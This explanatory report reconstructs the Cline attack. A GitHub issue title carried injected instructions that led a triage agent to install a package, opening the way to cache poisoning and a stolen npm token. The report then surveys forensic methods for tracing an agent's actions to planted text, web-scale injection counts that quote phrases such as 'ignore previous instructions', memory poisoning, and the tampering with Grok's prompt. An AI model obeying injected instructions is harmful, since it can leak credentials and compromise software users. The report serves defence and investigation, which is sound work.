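Cline is an open-source AI tool for programmers with about 5 million installations. Users install its command-line version from npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish version 2.3.0 there. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000.

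The usual explanation, which is probably correct, is that the attacker got the credential through prompt injection, by writing instructions into the title of a bug report that an AI agent read. The Hacker News (2026) describes how such an attack would work and adds that "this is exactly what happened". Some steps in this account have much better evidence than others, and the step that would make this an AI incident, the agent following the instructions in the title, is an inference.

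Most of what is known comes from *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the weakness, and from Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (2026) by Saoud Rizwan. Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) adds the events of 28 January, which Bargury reconstructed with the help of an AI investigation tool.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline sets up an AI agent to sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests) |
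| 1 January 2026 | Khan privately reports that outsiders can inject instructions; he gets no substantive reply |
| 28 January | An account named glthub-actions opens an issue with instructions in its title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release builds fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous correspondent tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
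| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Version 2.3.0 appears; Cline replaces it and revokes the token behind it |

### From an issue title to a publishing token

GitHub, where Cline keeps its code, lets a project run automated jobs called workflows. Cline's new workflow started whenever anyone opened an issue. It pasted the issue's title into a prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 and gave the model several tools, including a command shell. Any GitHub user could therefore add text to the prompt of an agent that could run programs.

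In the attack Khan worked out, the title looks like a technical notice and contains an instruction for the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Installing an npm package can run a script written by the package's author, so the model has no chance to inspect the code first. The package also appears to come from Cline. Anyone can copy a public GitHub project and change the copy, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub will serve such a change under the original project's address.

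Running code in this workflow gave an attacker little by itself, because the workflow could not change Cline's source code and held no publishing credentials. But it shared a build cache with the workflow that builds Cline's nightly releases. A build cache stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. The agent's workflow could not overwrite or delete cache entries, but since November 2025 GitHub had been removing the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache passed 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then save altered ones under the same names.

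At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly build would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, this time with access to Cline's publishing tokens. Those tokens also worked for ordinary releases. On npm, for example, a token is tied to a package, and Cline used the same package for nightly and ordinary releases.

Nobody disputes that Cline's workflow was open to prompt injection. The file was public, and Rizwan confirms the dangerous settings. This proves that an attack was possible but does little to narrow down who might have carried it out, because the weakness existed for seven weeks and Khan notes that another security company, Aikido, had already publicly described the same kind of mistake.

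### Whether the agent would obey

Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, changing the workflow only to turn on debug logging. He reports that Claude ran the install command in every attempt, and he shows one of the tool calls. This is strong evidence that the attack could work, because he used the same model and almost the same workflow.

It also helps that Khan ran a real workflow rather than a simulation. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 possible attack routes against AI agents on GitHub, both live and in simulation. Fourteen worked live. One simulator, AgentDojo, classified 10 of those as safe, and two others missed all 14, partly because a simulated command shell lacks the files and credentials that GitHub leaves on a real machine.

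The same study suggests that Claude does not always follow such text. Isbarov and colleagues put instructions into issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and none of the four attacks they tried worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.7. They did not test Opus 4.5, the model that Cline used. Some of their injected instructions were also for actions such as posting a credential in a public comment, which a model may be more likely to flag as suspicious than installing a helper.

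Khan does not say how many attempts he made. Bargury lists eight test issues on the mirror that asked for an installation. If those were the only attempts and all eight worked, the statistical method that Isbarov and colleagues use for their own small samples gives a 95% interval for the success rate with a lower bound of 68%. A single injected issue on Cline's real repository would probably have worked, and if it had failed, the attacker could have opened another.

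### The deleted issue

Someone did try this on the real repository, and Bargury found the attempt in GH Archive, a service that keeps copies of public GitHub events. At 03:39 UTC on 28 January, the account glthub-actions copied Cline's project. The account name has a lowercase L in place of the i in "github", so at a glance it looks like GitHub's own automation. Twelve minutes later the account opened issue 8904 and used the title to instruct the agent to install a package from that copy. About five minutes after that, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The issue and the account have since disappeared from GitHub.

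This is very clear evidence of intent. Someone reporting a real bug has no reason to tell an AI agent what to install, or to imitate GitHub's automation and relabel the report minutes later. The owner may have been a researcher looking for a reward rather than a criminal, as Bargury believes, but the act was deliberate in either case.

An archived issue title can differ from the text an agent read. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a related attack in which somebody edits an issue after the workflow starts but before the agent reads it. Cline's workflow took the title from the event that triggered it, so Claude probably received the title that GH Archive preserved.

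The archive has no record of what the agent did with that title, and it also lacks the attacker's main program. The package's install script downloaded a further script from a page that the account controlled, and only that further script would show whether the attacker targeted the cache or merely wanted to prove that code could run. Bargury writes that he could not recover the deleted pages, yet a list at the end of his post marks one of them as recovered. The post does not include the script.

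### The silent failure in the nightly build

After reporting the weakness, Khan kept checking Cline's public build logs in case somebody exploited it. In several nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February, he found that one step had failed without printing anything. That step normally cleans up after a job has fetched the project's source code.

Khan recognised the symptom because he had written a tool that can cause it. The tool, Cacheract, which he published to demonstrate cache attacks, replaces the definition of this clean-up step so that the attacker's code runs at the end of every job. If the replacement is faulty, the step fails silently. Khan says the step almost never fails for legitimate reasons. He also found that a build had loaded a cache entry that seemed to lack packages it should have contained. A damaged cache entry could explain the missing packages, but it would not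 normally change how the clean-up step behaves.

Together these make tampering with the cache very likely. Khan is unusually well placed to spot traces of his own tool, and Rizwan credits him with identifying signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. But Khan does not say how often the step fails on healthy projects, and an investigator would need that rate to calculate a likelihood ratio. Several failures in four days also should not count as independent indicators, since one bad cache entry could cause them all.

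Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had reached the cache through the issue-sorting agent, though he called this the most obvious path. Any workflow running on the project's main branch could write to the cache.

The dates fit the injected issue only loosely. Cache entries altered on the morning of 28 January would have been ready for the next night's build, but the first failures that Khan reports came on 31 January. The account kept opening and closing issues until then, so a later attempt may have been the one that worked. The first attempt may also have worked without causing a visible failure, because the clean-up step fails only when the attacker has botched the replacement. If so, the theft may have happened during a build whose log looks normal, rather than during the builds that look suspicious.

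### The release on npm

The evidence for the last step is much better, and none of it involves AI. According to Likhith, whose company StepSecurity monitors software registries, GitHub's automated system had published earlier versions of Cline to npm with a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and build. An ordinary user account, clinebotorg, published version 2.3.0 without one. StepSecurity's monitor flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared.

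Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, compared the registry's entry for 2.3.0, which has no attestation, with its entry for a nightly build from the same day, which has one. He inferred that the attacker had used a long-lived token. Cline had adopted the safer way of publishing but had apparently never turned off the old one. Cline confirms that the attacker used a token the company had failed to revoke.

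Cline then compared the package with version 2.2.3. The main program file has the same SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes) in both, and the other files match except for one. In that file, the attacker had raised the version number and added a line that installs OpenClaw. The package was still on npm when Plate wrote, so outsiders could check this themselves.

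The comparison shows what the attacker changed, but not how they got the token. If the attacker had tricked an employee into handing it over, the package and the registry entry would look the same.

The motive is also open to argument. Plate thinks the release has "more the character of a prank", and Bargury thinks it was a researcher's demonstration. Likhith treats OpenClaw as a dangerous implant because it has wide access to the user's machine and can install a permanent background service. But Plate points out that version 2.3.0 neither installed nor started that service. The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low, which fairly describes the damage but understates what somebody with that token could have done.

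### A clean audit with a live token

On 10 February, the day after Khan's disclosure, Cline told him that it had replaced the relevant credentials. That same day, the anonymous correspondent claimed to hold credentials that still worked for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered on 11 February that all the old tokens were "revoked and no longer valid". It had also audited every release since 21 December on npm and two extension marketplaces. All 41 npm versions matched the source code, and Cline concluded that its users did not need to do anything.

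The audit seems to have been accurate. It found no unauthorised release because the thief had not yet published one. But an audit of releases can detect a stolen token only after somebody has used it to publish. Until then, the audit finds nothing whether or not the token was stolen, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not have reassured anyone about the token.

The check on who published each npm version would have passed version 2.3.0 as well. Cline reported that its organisation's authorised accounts had published every version, but clinebotorg, the account that published 2.3.0, also looks like one of Cline's accounts. Comparing the release with the source code would have exposed it, as would checking for missing attestations.

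Cline's statement about the tokens was wrong. On 9 February its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They confirmed the change by checking npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear on that page. The staff should have tested the exposed token itself, particularly once somebody had claimed it still worked. Rizwan says Cline now requires this kind of check. The correspondent's claim about OpenVSX is harder to assess, because Rizwan says Cline successfully replaced that token on 9 February, and nobody has published a test of the credential the correspondent claimed to hold.

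After the unauthorised release, Cline extended the audit to 17 February and added a fourth channel, the marketplace for JetBrains editors. It traced the extension releases to recorded builds, compared npm packages file by file with the source code, and checked every change to the main branch of the repository. It found nothing unauthorised apart from version 2.3.0. This is good evidence that the attacker published only one release, but it doesn't show how they got in.

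### The missing trace

In his post-mortem, Rizwan describes the route as possible. He writes that an attacker "could craft an issue title" and could then fill the cache and plant altered entries. He states the failed replacement of the token and the release on 17 February as fact. In his later additions, Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" somebody who had exploited the same weakness.

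Other accounts are less cautious. The Next Web writes that an injected issue title let attackers steal the token. Snyk, a security company that is also a partner of Cline, says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw, although it later calls the origin of the odd cache failures unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* words this better, saying that the actor "reportedly exploited" the workflow. These accounts rely largely on Khan's analysis for the attack route, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

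The trace of the agent's run on issue 8904 would settle whether the injection worked, because it would show whether the agent ran the install command. An investigator would still have to test whether the issue's title caused the agent to run it, but in a run this short there would be few other possible causes.

Cline may not have the full trace. Khan switched on debug logging in his mirror before printing the tool call, which suggests that Cline's original workflow recorded less. Anthropic would also have processed the request. If it still kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, the default that Ezell and colleagues reported for 2025, its copy of the run would have expired around 27 February, three days after Cline published its post-mortem.

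A record of which workflow run saved the altered cache entries would be nearly as good. If the issue-sorting agent's run saved them, that would be hard to explain without prompt injection, because outsiders could feed only an issue into that run. None of Cline, Khan or Bargury has published such a record. On 10 February Cline told Khan that it was still reviewing past workflow activity, but the post-mortem does not report what the review found about the agent's runs.

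### Whether one person did it all

Bargury's post concludes with "HIGH confidence" that the person behind glthub-actions stole Cline's credentials and later published version 2.3.0. But his working notes from the day before, the *Claude Code transcript* (2026), rate the claim that this account published the release as "LOW" because there was no direct evidence for it, and the finished post doesn't provide any.

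The post shows that the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic shortly before, by hiding a shell command in a branch name. This supports Bargury's view that the account's owner was looking for weaknesses in GitHub workflows, but it doesn't show that the owner obtained the npm token. The author of the issue, the anonymous correspondent and the publisher of version 2.3.0 could be the same person or different people.

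An earlier draft of the notes also made a mistake that other investigators could easily make. It gave "MEDIUM" confidence to the idea that Khan himself ran glthub-actions, because the timing and technique were so similar. Khan denied it and identified the test accounts that were his. His mirror had been public, so anyone could have copied the wording from his test issues, which would explain the resemblance.

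Bargury then asked whether one of the addresses listed as the attacker's had come from Khan's article. It was a callback address, which records a visit when test code runs. The evidence contained two such addresses, one from Khan's tests and one from a comment on a repository belonging to glthub-actions. The revised notes rate the conclusion that Khan did not run the glthub-actions account as "HIGH". The only reason given is his denial, but the separate addresses are consistent with it.

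### What this kind of attack leaves behind

Instruction-like text from an outsider is the easiest indicator to find, if somebody has kept a copy. Some attackers hide it in a comment that the model reads but a browser does not display, so an investigator has to examine the raw text of an issue rather than the rendered page. The text shows only that someone attempted an injection. Attempts are common enough that Microsoft reports seeing them in public repositories that use AI agents from several vendors. Many fail, as the results for three Claude models in *GitInject* show, and some come from researchers testing their own copies of a project.

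A tool call unrelated to the task is better evidence that an attempt succeeded. The command in Khan's test would look ordinary in a list of commands, because programmers often install packages and the agent labelled this one as installing a helper. It becomes suspicious only when the investigator knows that the agent's job was to sort bug reports. Even then, the agent might have been trying to reproduce a reported bug, so the investigator has to check whether the issue's title named the same package. In this case, the only evidence of such a call comes from Khan's mirror.

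The most durable indicators are later effects in conventional logs, which here include the failed clean-up steps, the odd cache entry, the change of publishing account and the missing attestation. An outsider who opens an issue can close it and rewrite its title, as glthub-actions did, but cannot easily edit npm's records or GH Archive's copies. These effects can appear late, however, and the release came 20 days after the injected issue. They also look much the same whether the attacker began by deceiving an AI agent or by some older method. An investigator working backwards from the npm entry would reach the altered cache without finding any sign of AI. The investigator would then depend on a deleted issue, preserved by an outside archive, to suggest that an agent had been involved.

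## Experiments that trace an agent's action to the text that caused it

In the Cline case, a public archive preserved the injected instruction, but no published record shows whether the agent followed it. An investigator who has an agent's full context window can test whether an instruction caused an action by rerunning the model and seeing which text changes its behaviour. Without such a test, an injected instruction in the context window is weak evidence that it caused the action, because models do not act on most injected text.

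### Injected text on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common prompt injections are on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches and, after checking the surrounding text, kept 12,075 (43%) as injections. The rest were harmless, for example in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Further cases from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl, about eight pages per million contained an injection. The true figure is probably higher, because a list of known phrases misses unusual wording and other languages.

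Google scanned several editions of the same archive and also found that most matches were educational. Its staff searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, and reviewed the results by hand. The rest were mostly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were attempts to steal data. Some pages contained commands to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count for it, so it is hard to tell how many cases were added.

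The counts that Khodayari and colleagues give agree with this picture. Only 13 injections tried to extract secrets or a system prompt. The largest group, 8,469, instructed the model to produce garbage such as random numbers. About 4,100 tried to protect personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors. (One injection can belong to several groups.)

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, such as server headers, comments and metadata. This placement is good evidence that somebody wrote the text for a machine, but much weaker evidence about whom they wanted to harm. An attacker targeting the agent's user has reason to hide the text, and so does a site owner who only wants to get rid of scrapers, since human visitors have no use for it.

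Identical wording on many sites is also ambiguous. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint took shared templates as a sign of "organized tooling", although neither they nor Google found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. Some of this repetition may come from tooling, but people also copy lines from blog posts and install the same website software.

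The injections often stay on a page for a long time. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. If an agent had been reading such a page for months without trouble, the text alone does not explain why the agent misbehaved on a particular day, and the investigator should look for something else that changed, such as the model.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey these instructions, using 100 different injections from their collection. They asked 13 models to summarise each page, presented in four formats, and read all 5,200 responses. The models followed the injection in 81 responses, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text did so most often, in 8% of cases. In six responses the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The models had no tools and only one task, so these rates may not hold for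 agents that can send email or run programs.

The 1.6% is the chance that a model obeys an injection it reads. An investigator needs to know how likely it is that the injection caused a harmful action that has already happened. If the text contained an instruction to take exactly that action, and the model almost never does such a thing unprompted, the injection can be the most likely cause even if such instructions rarely work.

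### Counterfactual replay

The direct way to test a suspect passage is to run the recorded input with and without it:

1. Recover the context window exactly as the model received it, along with the model version and its settings.
2. Replace the agent's tools with stand-ins that return the recorded results, so that the replay does not send the data out a second time.
3. Decide in advance what counts as the harmful action.
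4. Run the unaltered input many times and count how often the action occurs.
5. Remove the passage, run the input as many times again, and compare.
6. Repeat with a harmless passage of the same length in the same place, because shortening the context can change the output by itself.

When the passage came from a web page, the replay has to use the page in the form the agent read. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed 3.9% of injections when they received the page as plain text, but only 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. Raw pages preserve clues that the text was hidden. They are also long, and in about a quarter of the raw-page runs the model produced no usable answer. An investigator who replays the raw page when the agent had read plain text could therefore wrongly conclude that the passage didn't cause the agent's action.

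In a hypothetical case, an assistant that handles a company's email has forwarded a contract to a stranger, and a supplier's document in its context window contains an instruction to do so. The investigator runs the recorded input 20 times, and the assistant forwards the contract 14 times. When the investigator removes the instruction and runs the input another 20 times, the assistant forwards the contract once.

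Fisher's exact test shows how surprising this difference would be if the line had no effect. In that case the 15 harmful runs would have fallen at random among the 40. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, the chance that at least 14 of them fall in the first 20 is

[C(20, 14) × C(20, 1) + C(20, 15) × C(20, 0)] / C(40, 15) ≈ 0.00002

This is the one-sided *p*-value, and it is small enough that chance alone is a very poor explanation for these results. It is not the probability that the line had no effect, which also depends on the other evidence.

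Now suppose the assistant forwards the contract in 3 of 20 runs with the line and 1 of 20 without it. The *p*-value is about 0.30, so the experiment neither shows that the line caused the forwarding nor rules it out. With the same proportions over 100 runs of each version (15 against 5), the *p*-value would be about 0.02.

The single harmful run without the line is important too, because it means that the assistant sometimes forwards contracts to strangers by itself. The original incident could have been one of those occasions. If the true rates are 70% with the line and 5% without it, the share of harmful runs that would not have happened without the line is at least

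1 − 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 93%

The same formula shows that an instruction that seldom works can still be the likely cause. If the agent takes the action in 2% of runs with the passage and 0.01% without it, the passage is responsible for at least 99.5% of the actions that occur when it is present. But this is hard to show by replay, as with Claude's intermittent faults. At a rate of 2%, the investigator needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. Failing to reproduce the action in a short replay is therefore weak evidence that the passage was harmless.

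An investigator with no particular suspect has to test every passage, and the chance of blaming a harmless one grows with the number of tests. With 200 harmless passages and a threshold of 0.05, up to ten on average may appear to have caused the action by chance. A simple correction is to multiply each *p*-value by the number of tests. The first result above remains significant after this correction, at 0.004. Testing 200 passages with 20 runs each takes 4,000 runs, plus those on the unaltered input, so investigators need a way to narrow the search first.

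### When removing one passage changes nothing

Removing passages one at a time can also miss the cause. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when a television series returns. The context contains a planted instruction to answer with a certain date and an article that gives the same date. If the investigator removes either one, the other still produces the answer, so neither seems to have any effect. An attacker can hide an instruction in the same way by planting it several times.

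This was a serious problem in their tests. Removing one passage at a time had a precision of about 0.2, so only about a fifth of the passages it flagged were malicious. Its recall, the share of malicious passages that it flagged, was even lower.

TracLLM tests groups of passages instead. Suppose the context has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five that contributed most. TracLLM keeps dividing the context in half until it has eight groups of 25. It scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits each of those in half and scores the new groups. After about six rounds, each group contains a single passage.

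TracLLM scores the groups by adding them to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and measuring how much each addition raises the probability of the recorded output. It repeats this with other orders. A group's average rise over all possible orders is its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each player's contribution to a joint result. In some orders, a planted instruction is added before its duplicates, which makes its effect visible.

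Random orders also reveal passages that work only in combination. For example, one passage might state Bob's favourite phrase and another might instruct the model to output Bob's favourite phrase, and neither has any effect without the other. Because many orders reveal nothing about a given passage, TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the rises. It also repeats the search with two simpler scores and gives each passage the highest of its three results.

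Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on long stories, meeting transcripts and collections of Wikipedia paragraphs, with average lengths of about 10,600 to 18,400 words. In each document they planted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, usually five times at random places. They then divided the documents into 100-word passages and used TracLLM to find the top five. Precision was between 0.94 and 0.98, and recall between 0.77 and 0.84. Recall was lower partly because an instruction that runs across two passages makes both malicious, so a document could contain more malicious passages than the five TracLLM could return.

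The researchers also tested whether the flagged passages mattered by removing them and running the model again. With three planted instructions, removing the flagged passages cut the attack's success rate on the Wikipedia documents from 77% to 3%. This check applies counterfactual replay to the flagged passages as a group, and it is more convincing than the scores.

TracLLM always returns as many passages as the investigator requests, whether or not any is malicious. When Wang and colleagues planted only one instruction and requested five passages, recall was 0.93 but precision fell to 0.24, so on average nearly four of the five returned passages were not malicious. Being on the list is therefore a reason to test a passage, but it does not show that the passage is malicious.

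The paper proves that if an output appears exactly when all the passages in some set are present, or exactly when at least one of them is, TracLLM with Shapley values will find the whole set, as long as the investigator requests enough passages. Under those conditions, an attacker would find it hard to write text that works but stays hidden. Real models don't always behave this consistently. For example, an instruction that works in 14 runs out of 20 does not meet the theorem's conditions. The paper also reports no attack designed specifically to defeat TracLLM.

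Asking a model which passages it relied on is much less reliable. When GPT-4o had to cite the sources of answers based on planted false statements, its precision on one dataset was 0.88. Its precision fell to 0.50 after the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts.

### Using the model's attention

TracLLM took between six and eleven minutes per case in the prompt-injection tests. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, describes a faster method that uses the model's attention weights. As a language model produces each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and a larger weight lets that token have more influence. AttnTrace runs the context and the recorded output through the model together and reads these weights.

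Averaging the attention weights across a passage works poorly. Attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, so most of the others add only noise. When several passages favour the same output, attention is also spread among them, so each gets a low score. AttnTrace addresses the first problem by averaging only the five highest weights in each passage. To address the second, it draws 30 random samples of the context, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages each passage's scores across the samples. In many samples, a planted instruction appears with fewer of its duplicates.

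The table gives results for the Wikipedia documents with an instruction planted five times.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Try each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Shapley values without the group search | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |

Trying each passage alone is as accurate as TracLLM here and about a hundred times faster, so it is a sensible first test. It fails when passages depend on each other. In a test with two instructions that worked together, it found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. In a similar test, AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM on such pairs.

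Wang and colleagues tried to defeat AttnTrace by using an optimisation program to add text to a malicious passage, so that the passage would still produce the wrong answer but draw little attention. The best versions produced the wrong answer in up to 98% of cases, but AttnTrace identified the passage every time. In the model they tested, text that could control the answer apparently also drew attention. However, the program tried to lower the average attention weight across the whole passage, whereas AttnTrace uses the five highest weights, so an attacker who tried to lower those five might do better. When the researchers split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them, AttnTrace's recall was between 0.77 and 0.87.

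Investigators often cannot read the attention weights of a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a substitute. They gave it the same context and the commercial model's output. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 60% of cases before they removed the passages that the substitute had picked out, and in none afterwards. This helps companies that have their own logs but use somebody else's model. But the attention weights come from a model that did not perform the harmful action, so the investigator still needs to replay the case on the original model.

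Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace on a real case. The newspaper Nikkei had found that authors from 14 universities hid instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for praise. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini review one of these papers, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace searched about 18,000 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first. The researchers do not report how the model reviewed the paper without the instruction. Language models can review papers favorably without being told to, so the ranking alone does not show that the instruction changed the verdict.

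### Searching for text that looks like an instruction

In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a method that splits the text into segments that each have a coherent meaning, identifies the segments that contain injected instructions, and then looks for data that the attacker supplied along with them. They report accurate results on eight existing attacks and eight designed by people who knew the method.

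Wang and colleagues got much worse results from PromptLocate on long documents. On the Wikipedia documents, it marked an average of about 1,173 tokens as injected, of which about 1,093 were clean. They suspect that the detector inside PromptLocate had not been trained on long texts. Bias against a rival method is less of a concern here because Jinyuan Jia co-wrote both papers.

PromptLocate is also less useful for establishing cause, because its detector flags passages that resemble an injection, and the model may have ignored them. It is unsuitable for attacks that contain no instruction, such as a planted false statement.

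### Poisoned retrieval stores and planted memories

A false statement in a retrieval store can change a model's answer even if it contains no instructions. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested this with three stores of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. For each target question they planted texts supporting a wrong answer, and the system fetched 50 texts to answer it. In one dataset, the model gave the attacker's answer to 68% of the questions with three planted texts per question, compared with 17% without any. So up to a quarter of the apparently successful attacks may have been mistakes the model would have made anyway.

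TracLLM and AttnTrace examine only the texts that reached the context window. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces RAGForensics, which looks for poison in the store itself. Checking every text would take too long and wrongly flag many harmless ones, so RAGForensics starts from a question that received a wrong answer, fetches the texts most relevant to it, and identifies the ones that caused the error. It then fetches again without them, which can bring up poisoned texts that ranked slightly too low the first time. It stops when it finds no more poison among the most relevant texts.

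In tests by Wang, Geng and colleagues, RAGForensics did about as well as AttnTrace when each planted text could produce the wrong answer on its own. RAGForensics did poorly when the attacker had split the instruction into pieces, because it evaluates each text separately, a weakness that an attacker who knows about it can easily exploit.

None of these methods can establish intent. In 2024 Google's search assistant suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its context contained a joke from the discussion site Reddit, which was not written as an attack. TracLLM can identify the joke as the cause, just as it can identify planted text.

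Some assistants also keep a memory, a retrieval store that the assistant itself writes to. Planted text can stay there long after the conversation that introduced it. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies had been planting preferences in assistants' memories. In a laboratory memory attack, Wang, Zou and colleagues put three malicious entries into the memory of an agent that works with health records. A trigger phrase in a later request made the agent retrieve those entries and act on them. The attack worked in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on how the researchers built the trigger. After they removed the five entries that TracLLM flagged, it worked in at most 7%.

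These tests show that an investigator can find the responsible entry, but it is harder to learn how the entry got there. Suppose an assistant's memory contains the sentence "The user prefers Acme for travel bookings". The user may have said so, the assistant may have inferred it from past bookings, or a web page may have contained an instruction to remember it. The stored sentence would be the same in each case, so only a record of the conversation and documents behind it would distinguish them. If the software saves just the sentence and a date, the investigator has to find that record in other logs. Replaying the task with and without the entry will still show whether it affects the assistant's recommendations.

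### Attacks that nobody notices

All these methods start from a harmful output that somebody has already noticed. *AttnTrace* lists the usual ways this happens: a developer finds the output in testing, a user complains, or an automatic check flags it. But an employee whose data leaked through EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability that needed no action from the user, might have seen no strange answer and so had nothing to report.

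The investigation would have to start elsewhere, perhaps with a request to an unfamiliar address in the network logs. The investigator would then trace that request to the response that caused it, and then to the response's context window, if the operator still had it.

The investigator also has to trace the part of the output that did the harm. If an assistant gives the user a correct summary and sends data elsewhere in the same response, tracing the summary will lead to the harmless documents it came from. Wang, Zou and colleagues similarly recommend splitting long outputs into separate statements and tracing each one.

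### When the incident may be an ordinary failure

An investigator usually chooses a tracing method before knowing whether anybody attacked the system. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied methods built to trace poison to ordinary failures in systems where several AI agents work together, and report that the methods were not effective. Their explanation is that an attack often leaves a detectable trace even when the attacker tries to hide it, whereas an ordinary failure tends to build up from small missteps and poor coordination, so there may be no single bad text to find.

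Suppose one agent reads the delivery date 3/4 as 3 April when the supplier meant 4 March. A second agent reports the delivery as late, and a third cancels the order. A method that lists the five most influential passages would probably include the supplier's message. The message influenced the cancellation, but it was correct, and an investigator who had assumed an attack might suspect the supplier.

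Xia and colleagues propose AgentLocate, a method for ordinary failures that looks for the earliest step at which correcting one action would have prevented the failure. A language model reads the log and names an agent and a step. Other models review that choice and give their own, with a confidence score for each, and AgentLocate adds up the votes. The researchers then use the reviews to train the first model further. They report better results than existing methods on two collections of failures, but also report that neither the first model's guess before this training nor the vote was accurate enough by itself. AgentLocate relies on a model's opinion of what would have happened rather than rerunning the system with the corrected action.

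AgentLocate has the opposite blind spot to the poison tracers because it has no category for an attacker. If an agent obeys a planted instruction, the tool blames the agent, since correcting that one action would prevent the harm and so meets the tool's definition. When investigators don't know the type of incident, they can treat results from AgentLocate or a poison tracer only as suggestions about what to test.

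An investigator can replace everything that came from outsiders, such as web pages, incoming emails and retrieved documents, with harmless text of the same kind. If the action continues at the same rate, no planted document is needed to explain it, and the investigator can examine the system prompt, the software and the model. If the action stops, something in the replaced material contributed, and TracLLM or AttnTrace can help find it. Because the test replaces all the outside text at once, a second copy of an instruction can't keep causing the action after the first is removed. The test may also remove an innocent cause, such as the ambiguous date, so the investigator still has to read whatever the search finds.

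Replay becomes less reliable over many steps. Xia and colleagues point out that changing one step often changes the later prompts, the tool results and the way the agents coordinate, so repeated runs may not point to the same cause. An investigator can avoid some of this by replaying only one response, with everything before it exactly as recorded, but replaying the wrong response can miss the cause. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction at step 3, writes "next, send the file to the supplier" in its notes, and sends the file at step 9. Removing the instruction from the context window at step 9 may change nothing, because the agent's note is still there. The investigator has to go back to step 3 and test whether the agent writes the note when the instruction is absent.

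## Suspected insiders: Grok's system prompt and ByteDance's training runs

When outside text does not explain harmful behaviour, the cause may be in the system prompt, the software or the model, all of which employees change as part of their jobs. A saboteur may use the same account and tools as a colleague doing ordinary work, so the investigator has to find out whether a change was authorised and what it was for.

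### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two days later xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. Neowin (2025) adds that somebody made the change at about 3:15 a.m., bypassing xAI's review process for prompts. The company did not say who it was.

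xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

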